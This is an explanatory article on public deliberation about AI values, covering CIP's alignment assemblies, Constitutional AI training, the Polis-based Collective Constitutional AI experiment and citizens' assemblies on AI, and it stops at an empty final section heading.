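# Alignment Assemblies and Collective Constitutional AI: Public Deliberation on the Values of AI Models

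## What an alignment assembly is

In an alignment assembly, organisers ask members of the public about a specific decision on artificial intelligence (AI) and take the answers to the people who will make that decision. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a grant-funded American nonprofit, named the process and ran the first assemblies in 2023. Its partners included OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. In the Anthropic assembly, about 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the result.

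### Who decides how a model behaves

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, but much about its conduct is still undecided, such as whether it should explain how to pick a lock, give an opinion on abortion, or tell an anxious user bluntly that a business plan is bad. The developer settles such matters in later training, whether or not anyone writes the choices down. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if they stay hidden. They had chosen the principles for their own work at Anthropic in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should choose them again. Anthropic's later blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, similarly acknowledged that the developers had played an "outsized role" in selecting Claude's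 values, because employees had curated its principles.

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded CIP to widen that circle. Siddarth had been a political economist at Microsoft, and Huang a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. Huang had also published a study in which people chose principles for AI from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for having people choose rules without knowing their own place under them. Both described how they came to the subject in a recorded conversation, OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023).

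The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argued in its founding white paper that free-market accelerationists sacrifice safety, technocrats who would entrust dangerous technology to a few people sacrifice participation, and those who want to halt or shrink technological development sacrifice progress. CIP proposed to look for institutions that keep all three. One of its first planned projects was a citizens' assembly on when and how to deploy language models.

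CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the post that announced the assemblies, made the argument more specific. By default, technologists build, investors choose what they build, and regulators steer technology away from the worst risks. CIP thought this arrangement was too slow and too coarse for AI. A handful of firms set the direction under market pressure, and governments were still arguing over the basics of social media. CIP therefore wanted to take public input directly to the few groups with power over AI, within months instead of the decades the usual process takes.

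That is a decent case for more outside influence on AI companies, but a weaker one for this kind of influence, since a reader who accepts all of it might prefer faster regulation by elected governments. CIP did not reject regulation, and it counted policymakers among the people it wanted to reach. Siddarth's reason for starting with the companies was practical. She told Democracy Technologies, a publication that covers digital participation, that the consequential decisions were happening inside the companies at that moment.

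### The parts of an assembly

Four things make up an alignment assembly: a decision, a public, a method of input and an organisation that will respond.

The decision has to be concrete enough for participants' answers to change something. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the report on the OpenAI assembly, treats this as a key principle of the programme. The decision in that assembly was which risks developers should build evaluations for, an evaluation being a test of how a model behaves. Few people outside the field could design such a test, as Siddarth said in an interview that Andresen (2023) summarised for OpenAI in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. The organisers therefore asked people what they wanted to make sure of, and translated the answers into evaluations themselves. Every assembly involves some translation of this kind, which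 leaves the organisers with a good deal of discretion.

Choosing the public is not neutral either. In OpenAI's recorded conversation, Huang laid out the options: a representative sample of a country, the people a technology is most likely to harm, or the people who already use it, who may be "the most enthusiastic people in the room". For a new technology, nobody knows yet who is most likely to be harmed. CIP mostly chose representative samples when it worked with the American companies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the research paper on the Anthropic assembly, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue that whichever public organisers choose, they should name it explicitly, because different publics hold different values and a sample of American adults cannot represent humanity.

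CIP calls the organisation that responds a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable with participants, consider the findings and reply to them, but it did not agree to adopt them. Anthropic went further and agreed to train a small experimental version of Claude, not the version customers used, on whatever principles resulted. Neither company paid CIP, and Democracy Technologies reports that CIP kept editorial control. CIP's independence from Anthropic was limited, however, because two of the four people who led their joint project were Anthropic employees.

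### Counting votes and reasoning together

Alignment assemblies differ most from what the word "assembly" suggests in how participants give input. Huang and colleagues place their work between two schools of democratic thought. Social choice theorists take people's preferences as they are and study rules for combining them. Deliberative theory developed partly in reaction, and its adherents care about what happens to preferences when people have to give each other reasons.

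Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a chatbot should refuse medical questions, and 600 say yes. A vote treats everyone equally, costs little, and could as easily include a million people, but it doesn't show why they voted as they did. A discussion might reveal that the 600 fear wrong dosages, that many of the 400 live hours from a doctor, and that nearly everyone could accept an option that wasn't on the ballot, an answer that lists the danger signs and explains when to seek help. But a real discussion needs a small group and at least several hours. Siddarth calls this the trade-off between scale and nuance.

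A wiki survey lets respondents add their own items, which later respondents then vote on. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, started from a known weakness of questionnaires. When researchers asked people what they valued in a job and offered five answers, virtually everyone picked one of the five. When they asked the same question without supplying answers, nearly 60% gave an answer outside that list. In a wiki survey, people can also answer as many or as few questions as they like, and the software can select the next items to show based on which votes would be most informative.

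New York City used the method in 2010, when the Mayor's Office put up 25 seed ideas for a greener city on All Our Ideas, the website that Salganik and Levy had built. Visitors saw two ideas at a time and chose the better one. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 ideas of their own. Since nobody sees every pair, a statistical model estimates how much each respondent would value each idea, including ideas added after the respondent had left. Each idea then gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea.

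CIP used All Our Ideas for the OpenAI assembly. For the Anthropic assembly it used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one statement at a time, lets them vote agree, disagree or pass, and groups them by voting pattern. Participants set part of the agenda, which is a real gain over a poll, but they only vote on each other's statements and don't have to answer objections. Salganik and Levy even put the results on a separate screen from the voting so that respondents would not follow the crowd, which is good practice for measuring opinions but gives people little opportunity to change them. Huang and colleagues' hope that such tools combine the best of voting and deliberation therefore seems generous.

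A citizens' assembly is at the deliberative end. A group chosen by lot hears evidence, discusses it over several days and makes recommendations. The best-known modern case is Ireland's, which led to the legalisation of abortion in 2018. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, says in its guide *during the assembly* that members first agree on rules for working together and shared criteria for judging solutions, with help from facilitators. The host also opens by stressing a commitment to implement the members' recommendations, which is a stronger promise than a committed audience makes.

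### Selection by lot and quota-matched panels

The two kinds of process also recruit participants differently. In the ideal version of sortition, or selection by lot, organisers draw names from the whole population and everyone has the same chance of being chosen. In practice, many of the people drawn say no. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), organisers usually invite a large random sample, collect those who accept into a pool of volunteers, and then draw the panel at random from that pool.

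The volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the population, so organisers usually adjust the final draw to compensate. If 700 women and 300 men volunteer for a panel of 100 with fifty places for each sex, each woman has about a 7% chance of being selected and each man about 17%. Adding quotas for age, education and region can leave some volunteers with almost no chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* is part of a line of research on algorithms that meet the quotas while keeping individual chances as fair as possible. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) is an earlier attempt at the same problem.

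CIP's American panels used quotas but did not choose people by lottery. For the Anthropic assembly, the organisers hired a survey company, PureSpectrum, to recruit about 1,000 adults who matched the American population on age, gender, income and region. The OpenAI panel matched the census on the same four traits; half its members were women, for example, and 37.3% lived in the South. A panel recruited this way resembles the country on the chosen traits but may differ greatly from it on others. Huang and colleagues could not include race, because the company's tools did not track it. Inviting people at random helps because it tends to balance even the traits that nobody has thought to measure. Some of that balance is lost when people decline, so the difference between the two methods is smaller in practice than in theory.

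Democracy Technologies concluded that the alignment assemblies did not meet the usual standards for citizens' assemblies, citing shortcomings including the online-only format and the unclear effect of the results. Siddarth did not really dispute this. She said CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but chose to run pilots.

### How Constitutional AI works

The Anthropic assembly could affect a model's behaviour only if the training method could use sentences from the public. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, can do this because it uses a written list of principles, the constitution, in two stages of training.

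In one example from the developers' paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. In the first stage, the developers ask the same model to criticise its reply against a principle and then rewrite it. The new reply calls the hack an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Training on many such rewrites produces a model that already behaves somewhat better.

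The second stage runs on comparisons:

1. The improved model writes two responses to a prompt. Say that response A still names the app, while response B declines and explains why.
2. A separate model, the feedback model, receives the prompt, both responses and one principle drawn at random from the constitution. A principle in the 2022 paper asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the Anthropic assembly all the principles took the form "Choose the response that...".
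3. The feedback model gives a probability to each option, perhaps 5% to A and 95% to B.
4. A third model, the preference model, learns from a great many such judgments to give any response a score.
5. The chatbot answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores in step 4 commonly follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the responses have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted probability that B wins is $1/(1+e^{-(s_B-s_A)})$. To match a judgment of 95% for B, the preference model has to learn to score B about 2.9 points higher than A.

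Bai and colleagues used 16 principles in this stage and generated 182,831 comparisons from them. They also kept 135,296 comparisons by human raters, who judged which responses were more helpful, so the constitution governed only what counted as harmless. The principles shape the chatbot's tendencies during training rather than filtering its finished answers, so it can still give answers that violate them. Democracy Technologies overstates the method when it describes Claude as giving only answers that comply with its principles.

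Before Constitutional AI, developers relied on human raters for harmlessness too, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The mechanics from step 4 onwards are the same, but the model learns its values from tens of thousands of separate choices of one response over another, usually made without reasons and often unpublished. As Bai and colleagues point out, nobody can read through all these choices and summarise their combined effect. A citizen who objects to the result therefore has no stated value to challenge. A principle is a written sentence, so people can argue about it, vote on it or propose a better one, and the developer can then retrain the model without paying for new harmlessness ratings. CIP chose Constitutional AI for this reason, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

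However, the public controls only the wording of the principles. If people ask for the most respectful response, the feedback model selects that response in each of many thousands of cases. Bai and colleagues warned that automating such judgments could obscure how decisions are made, and suggested having the feedback model write out its reasoning as a partial remedy.

### The 2023 programme

CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* lists the five assemblies in CIP's 2023 programme and their core questions. In March, CIP asked participants in the Summit for Democracy, an intergovernmental meeting initiated by the White House, what policymakers around the world thought generative AI would do to democracy. The OpenAI assembly, with voting in June, asked which risks and harms of language models the American public wanted to measure and mitigate. The assembly with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which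 began in August, asked how government policy should respond to generative AI on issues from copyright to bias. The Anthropic assembly asked what principles of behaviour the public wanted AI to follow. The Creative Commons assembly asked how that nonprofit, which publishes a widely used family of open copyright licences, should respond when developers train AI on works under those licences. According to CIP's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), four other people ran this assembly in October with CIP's support.

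## Public panels on AI risk: the OpenAI assembly and citizens' assemblies

### Ranking risks in pairs

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They mostly chose between two endings at a time on All Our Ideas, but could also add their own.

Staff at the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 seed statements. Each corresponded to something an evaluator might examine: what kind of harm a model does, whom it affects, or who measures the harm and how often. One was "The language model does not pretend to be human." Participants added 44 more that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136.

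CIP calls a statement's result its priority score and describes it as a ratio of wins to losses. In Salganik and Levy's version, if $p_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that a random respondent prefers statement $i$ to statement $j$, and there are $K$ statements, the score is

$$s_i=\frac{100}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

A score of 67 therefore means that a statement beats other statements about two times in three, not that 67% of Americans agree with it. Every vote has one winner and one loser, so the average score is always 50, however worried the voters are. A statement that nearly everyone accepts will still score below 50 if people think most of the others matter more.

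The highest-scoring statement, at 67, came from a participant who wrote that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". "Sufficient regulations" came second with 66. Controls to detect hate speech and planned violence (64), using AI to help people and not hurt them (64), and keeping it from "subversive purposes" (63) followed. A call to scrap regulations and disclaimers and "just let it run wild" came last with 20.

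CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how to handle risks in general, scored highest. Misuse, which covers scams, disinformation and weapons, came fourth. It ranked highest among the eleven categories of specific harm, ahead of unreliable answers and AI "taking over". The fear that governance would be overbearing scored lowest. CIP concluded that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any specific risk, want to avoid overreliance, and worry about misuse.

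### How far the ranking supports the findings

CIP wrote two thirds of the statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 330. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the platform, presents this as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That seems mostly right, but statements that join a wiki survey late collect fewer votes, so their scores are noisier and more likely to land at either extreme. CIP reported the scores without margins of error, and only four points separate first place from fifth.

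The finding that people care more about governance than about specific risks is less certain, because pairwise voting favours general statements. Suppose one voter worries most about scams, another about job losses and a third about biased answers, and all three rank regulation second. Regulation then beats each harm by two votes to one, although nobody ranked it first. The finding may still be true, but the same ranking could result if people each cared most about a different harm.

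It is similarly unclear how much participants worried about overreliance, because the winning statement also mentioned public understanding, and a vote for it could have been a vote for either idea. CIP placed its proposed tests for overreliance under "cognitive impact", a category of three statements that ranked twelfth of the 15. Much of the evidence that people feared dependence in particular comes from a later conversation between six participants and OpenAI.

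The evidence that participants rejected a "Wild West" is stronger. That statement scored 13 points below the next-lowest, which scored 33, and clumsy wording alone would hardly explain the gap. However, the question asked about safety, which put a statement against regulation at a disadvantage, and the category on overbearing governance had only three statements. A statement at the other extreme, that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons", also scored poorly, with the third-lowest result at 35.

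### The statement that moderators removed

CIP's moderators used criteria they had set in advance to remove duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and statements that CIP could not act on. Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

CIP excluded the question of whether AI should exist because it wanted a list of risks for which someone could build evaluations, and no evaluation can settle that question. The ranking therefore reflects participants' concerns on the assumption that companies would keep building AI. People whose main concern was that companies should not build it had to choose among safeguards, and their votes counted as support for safeguards.

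The moderators also applied the rule unevenly. They let participants vote on one extreme, getting rid of regulations, but not on the other, abolishing AI, even though OpenAI could do neither. The call to get rid of regulations finished last and became evidence for CIP's first finding.

It might have done badly, as the comparison with nuclear weapons did, but later polling suggests that the broader question was worth asking. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. A pause is a milder demand than never touching AI, and opinion may have moved in three years. But a company can act on a call to pause, so even a strict reading of the criterion would not exclude it.

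### OpenAI's reply

To fill the roundtable, CIP asked participants whether they would like to attend, contacted the first few who said yes, and spoke to them for 15 to 30 minutes to make sure they were serious. The six people who attended were therefore not a representative sample of the 1,000. One, a daily user of ChatGPT, compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to find their way from memory, and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Another had thought he was teaching the chatbot through his conversations and learned at the meeting that he generally wasn't.

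CIP made six recommendations, most of them addressed to companies:

1. Monitor the effects of models after release.
2. Build evaluations for overreliance.
3. Show that they enforce their acceptable-use policies.
4. Share data on how people really use the models.
5. Explain the technology in plain language.
6. Create lasting forums for public input, which CIP also asked of governments and civil society.

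OpenAI's written response was two paragraphs long. The company agreed outright on one point, that overreliance needs "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation". It said it was dedicated to understanding the effects of its systems after release and sharing what it learned. On public input, it pointed to its network of outside testers and an existing programme that funded ten teams to experiment with democratic input. Its only commitment to future work was to "advancing research initiatives and fostering partnerships" in line with the recommendations. OpenAI named no evaluation it would build, set no date, and did not address the request to show that it enforces its usage policies.

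OpenAI had still kept its promise, and it had also sent the poll to some of its own users. But a committed audience only has to consider the results and respond, which a company can do without changing anything, and the participants had no further recourse.

### A county assembly in Washington State

Snohomish County, part of the Seattle metropolitan area, has more than 870,000 residents. In 2026 it asked a citizens' assembly the narrower question of how the county government itself should use AI. Journalists had found officials in two nearby cities using chatbots for press releases, contracts and replies to constituents. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), a local newspaper editorial, adds that at least one city worker had prompted an AI tool to favour one software supplier over another. The winning contract cost $1 million more than the losing bid.

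The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. The organiser, Civic Genius, mailed 15,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social-service organisations and care providers, to reach people who might have no permanent address. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, software then drew a representative panel of 40 at random from those who responded. Each member would receive $500 for about 40 hours' work.

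Not all of them came. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 attended on the first day and 29 were present for the final recommendations. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, also counts 29. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a later panel discussion, still gives the number of residents who deliberated as 40.

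The members spent the first weekend questioning experts, including academics, a law professor and a former prime minister of Norway. They spent the second weekend working through options in pairs and small groups. On the third, they edited proposals on screens at their tables and then voted anonymously, with the count visible to everyone. A proposal needed more than 80% to pass, or at least 24 of the 29 votes. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed.

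The Snohomish assembly's recommendations are much more specific than anything in the OpenAI ranking, where participants could only back "sufficient regulations". The assembly recommended that when an algorithm's decision harms a resident, a county employee must check it by hand and offer a way to appeal. The county should tell residents immediately, in plain language or with an obvious banner, when they are dealing with an AI. It should also audit its systems, with the riskier ones on a schedule that reflects the risk. People reach proposals like these by asking what happens when a system gets a particular person's case wrong, as members did. Members also asked what happens to residents' data when a supplier changes owners.

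However, an 80% threshold favours uncontroversial proposals. A proposal that 70% of members supported would have failed, while the one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which almost nobody could oppose. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, praised the recommendations as "pretty implementable" and contrasted them with ideas such as banning all data centres. Still, the Snohomish members started without a list of proposals, so nobody removed the more drastic options before they could discuss them.

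Most of the evidence about how well the discussions went comes from people with a stake in them. Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Civic Marketplace, a procurement company. Its chief executive was one of the experts who addressed the assembly, and he praised it most warmly. The choice of speakers matters a good deal in such assemblies, because members arrive knowing little about the subject and rely on the speakers for much of what they learn.

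The council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond. The Herald expected it to explain which proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Within days the council recognised their work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, but this did not amount to adopting the recommendations. When New America announced its November discussion, with two councilmembers among the speakers, it reported that the assembly had approved 35 recommendations but mentioned no ordinance. The council had formally promised little more than OpenAI had, but it can turn a recommendation into law, and residents who dislike its response can vote against its members.

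### Three earlier panels

Earlier assemblies on AI had varied widely in their ties to decision-makers. The People's Panel on AI met in London in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven people chosen to reflect the diversity of the public. They spent several days at public events, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to its recommendations.

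Belgium's government commissioned a panel of 60 randomly selected residents to say what they wanted from European AI policy. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, in March, before the panel had finished, so its recommendations came too late for the Act but could still inform later policy.

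Taiwan's assembly has the best claim to have affected a law. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertising, much of which used fake celebrity endorsements. It selected 447 of the volunteers to match the population. They met by video for a day in groups of about ten, and large majorities wanted platforms to verify advertisers' identities and be liable for scam losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud act with provisions of both kinds.

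Four months from discussion to statute is fast, and the format shows that deliberation can extend beyond a few dozen people in a room. But it is hard to say how much of the result the assembly caused. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the participants may have given a planned law public backing more than they shaped its content. That backing would still have been useful, since the platforms had reason to resist. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, warns that people can participate online without influencing decisions unless an institution commits itself to act. In Taiwan, the ministry that asked the question belonged to a government that could propose the law.

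### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, three years after CIP's moderators set aside the question of whether to build AI at all, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, by then also a senior research fellow at CIP, replied in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that agreement among chief executives would not stop the AI race. They proposed a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the AI laboratories and national governments.

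In game theory terms, Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others takes the hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, so promises to cooperate fail even when everyone believes them.

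A little doubt about the other hunters can be enough to make the hunt collapse. In an invented example, a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 6, and waiting at a post that others have abandoned is worth nothing. Staying is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 60%. With five other hunters, each 90% reliable and acting independently, that chance is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so the hunt collapses although nobody wanted it to.

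Here the stag is AI development slow enough to make safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing on. The players lack assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness all the players believe. Amodei and Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which is a start on verification. But evaluators cannot reassure a company's rivals, let alone a rival government, if the company engages them and defines the risk thresholds they use. An assembly under the US or Chinese government would have the same problem, because the other government would have no reason to trust it.

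This is a good argument for independent thresholds, but it depends on the race being a stag hunt. A company or government that expects to win, and to survive winning, may prefer the lead to a shared slowdown. For that player the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and even a credible observer will not persuade it to slow down.

An assembly independent of every government would also lack authority, because nobody would be obliged to answer it. Snohomish's assembly reported to a council and Taiwan's to a ministry. The United Nations could receive an independent assembly's report. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make citizen deliberation central to such international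 processes. This would give an assembly a route to governments but make it somewhat less independent of them, and Landemore and Tang's case depends on independence.

Critics also doubt that a global panel would know enough. *World citizen assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s. It might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change a long-term problem, and governments could have cited that verdict for decades. The post also predicts that in most countries the safety of advanced AI wouldn't come up by default. The Snohomish assembly is a partial answer. Jared Mead, a county councilmember, said its members probably knew more about AI by the end than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. But they were judging when a county should disclose its use of a chatbot,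 and residents are already authorities on that in a way. Whether a new model is too dangerous to train further is partly a technical question. An assembly would depend on evaluators to measure the risk, and would be better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The hardest objection to citizens' assemblies on AI may be that they are too slow, and Landemore has conceded much of it. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for these assemblies. Landemore later wrote in Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that, given a few years, the right course would be to deliberate in person in as many countries as possible and end with a global assembly, but that there may not be enough time. One American county took a year to go from the council's vote to a set of recommendations.

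DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* responds to the objection by suggesting that deliberation might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safer. That works if the companies wait for the assembly, which they have trouble doing. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a more practical approach to emergencies, in which one assembly sets limits beforehand on what officials may do and another can review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Citizens would then not have to deliberate as fast as a crisis demands, though somebody would have to convene the first assembly before the crisis began.

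## Collective Constitutional AI: how public votes became a constitution

Participants in the Anthropic assembly opened a web page with the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and voted on one rule after another. They read there that the chatbot would be "widely used", although the model Anthropic trained was only an experiment. After 30 votes they could add rules of their own, and after 40 they could finish, whereas members of the Snohomish assembly spent about 40 hours on their recommendations. The organisers of the Anthropic assembly called the whole process, from the votes to the trained model, Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI).

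### Who could vote

Besides filling its demographic quotas, PureSpectrum, the survey company, screened people with two questions. One asked which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other asked what news they had read in the last four months. The answer choices for both included generative AI among decoys such as TikTok and food. Only people who picked generative AI both times could take part.

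The organisers added the screening because their pilots without it had gone badly. In their blog post, Huang and colleagues quote a submission that starts "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". It reads more like someone tapping a phone's suggested words to collect a fee than someone who knows little about AI. The screening excluded such people, but also anyone who answered honestly that they did not follow AI.

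Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT once is a much easier test than having both read about generative AI and talked about it recently, so the share of Americans who would have passed is presumably well below 58%. The panel had about the right number of older people and Southerners, but only those who kept up with AI. It's hard to say which way this affected the results, since people who follow the subject could be keener on chatbots than other people, or more worried about them.

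The organisers had considered recruiting through social-media advertisements, their own contacts or groups such as Black in AI, but decided that a national sample was a more manageable start. They picked the United States partly because several of them lived there. The quotas did not cover race or political party. The organisers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, because of the privacy risks and because they did not want to claim to speak for particular groups. As a result, readers cannot tell from the paper whether older participants, for example, wanted different rules.

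### From 1,127 statements to 275

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements because participants in pilots without them had proposed out-of-scope rules. Seven drew on Anthropic's own constitution. The rest ranged from "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" to deliberately divisive ones about free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and removed about three quarters of them, leaving 275. Many of those removed were duplicates or nonsense. Others asked for something no constitution can provide, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". CIP reworded statements where it could, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users".

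The published figures include two different participant totals. The paper reports 1,002 people, but the two opinion groups in its chart have 708 and 386 members, or 1,094 in total. According to the blog post, the chart uses raw data from before the organisers removed invalid participants and comments. The paper's average of 34 votes per person matches neither total, since 38,252 votes come to about 38 each for 1,002 people and 35 each for 1,094. Dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements does give about 34, so the paper's figure may be the average per statement instead.

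### How Polis forms groups

Polis groups people by how they voted, whatever the statements were about. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Where someone never saw a statement, the software fills in the average of the votes that other people cast on it.
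2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the rows differ most, each of them a weighted mix of statements. Every participant gets a position along both, which makes a flat map on which people who voted alike sit close together.
3. K-means clustering divides the map. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until nothing changes.
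4. The software tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

In this case, participants cast about 38 votes each on 275 statements, which filled roughly one cell in seven of the table. Averages filled the rest, so much of the table was guesswork. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises two further problems. Principal component analysis was not designed for data as coarse as agree-or-disagree votes, and k-means can leave some people far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them.

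The blog post reports a high degree of consensus, "though Polis did identify two separate opinion groups". *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that Polis's search for the number of groups starts at two, so it cannot return a single group. Finding two groups is therefore very weak evidence that Americans fall into two camps on AI.

### Whether the method is majority rule

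The groups matter because they decide which statements survive. For each statement $s$, the organisers calculated its group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the estimated chance that a random member of each group $g$ agrees:

$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement that everyone accepts scores 1, and a statement that one whole group rejects scores 0, however popular it is with other groups. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution.

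Small and colleagues designed the score to guard against a tyranny of the majority, although choosing the most popular statements sounds like majority rule. The example below shows how, using two invented statements and the real group sizes.

| Invented statement | Group A (708) | Group B (386) | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should joke with users | 98% agree | 70% agree | 88% agree | 0.69 |
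| The AI should use short words | 86% agree | 85% agree | 86% agree | 0.73 |

The rule about jokes is more popular than the rule about short words, but only the rule about short words gets in. Under majority rule, both would get in easily. Even if everyone in Group A agreed with a statement, 28% of Group B, or about a tenth of all participants, could keep it out by disagreeing or passing. One vote in Group B also moves the score nearly twice as far as one in Group A, because Group B is smaller.

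However, this protects only the minorities that the clustering finds. Suppose that 50 people share an objection and everyone else agrees. The score falls only to 0.93 if all 50 are in Group A, or to 0.87 if they are all in Group B, so the statement passes comfortably either way. The 50 might be everyone on the panel who uses a screen reader, but if they vote like other people on most subjects, nothing in their votes would lead Polis to put them in a group of their own.

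The same votes can also give different results if the boundary between the groups moves. If the people who disliked the rule about jokes had been spread evenly across both groups, 88% of each group would have agreed with it, and the rule would have scored 0.78 and passed.

The scores are also subject to sampling error. The average statement received about 139 votes, perhaps 50 of them from Group B. With 50 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so statements that scored 0.69 and 0.73 would be practically indistinguishable. The paper gives no margins of error for the scores.

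### From statements to principles

Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then went down the public's list in order of GAC until they had 95 as well. This put the cutoff at 0.723, which nobody had chosen as the right level of agreement, and a statement with 84% agreement in both groups just missed it. The researchers wanted the two texts to be comparable, and they feared that training might fail on a constitution of an unfamiliar length. The precaution was sensible for the experiment, but it meant that the length of the company's document determined how much of the public's input counted.

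The organisers then merged statements that overlapped. Three of the remaining statements were about prejudice. The first was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and the other two were against encouraging racism and against discriminating by race or sexual preference. Three people merged the statements independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on one sentence. The organisers rewrote it in the form that the training method uses. The finished principle begins "Choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism" and also covers prejudiced remarks and discrimination. The organisers had written the first statement themselves as a seed, so this principle came only partly from the public.

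This merging reduced the 95 ideas to 75 principles and changed the weight of each idea. Because training draws principles at random, the three merged statements on racism and sexism together counted only as much as "Choose the response that is more convenient". Anthropic's constitution contains repetitions, such as the word "harmless", which appears six times. The organisers removed the public's repetitions because Polis does not show everyone every statement, so people may submit an idea without knowing that someone else already has. But they admit in the blog post that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are not sure they chose correctly.

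Participants mostly voted on commands, which the template reworded as comparisons. "The AI should never sexually harass users" became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". If both responses are bad, the feedback model still picks one of them. The organisers considered a template that quoted each public statement unchanged, but rejected it because it departed from a style they knew worked.

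### The two constitutions

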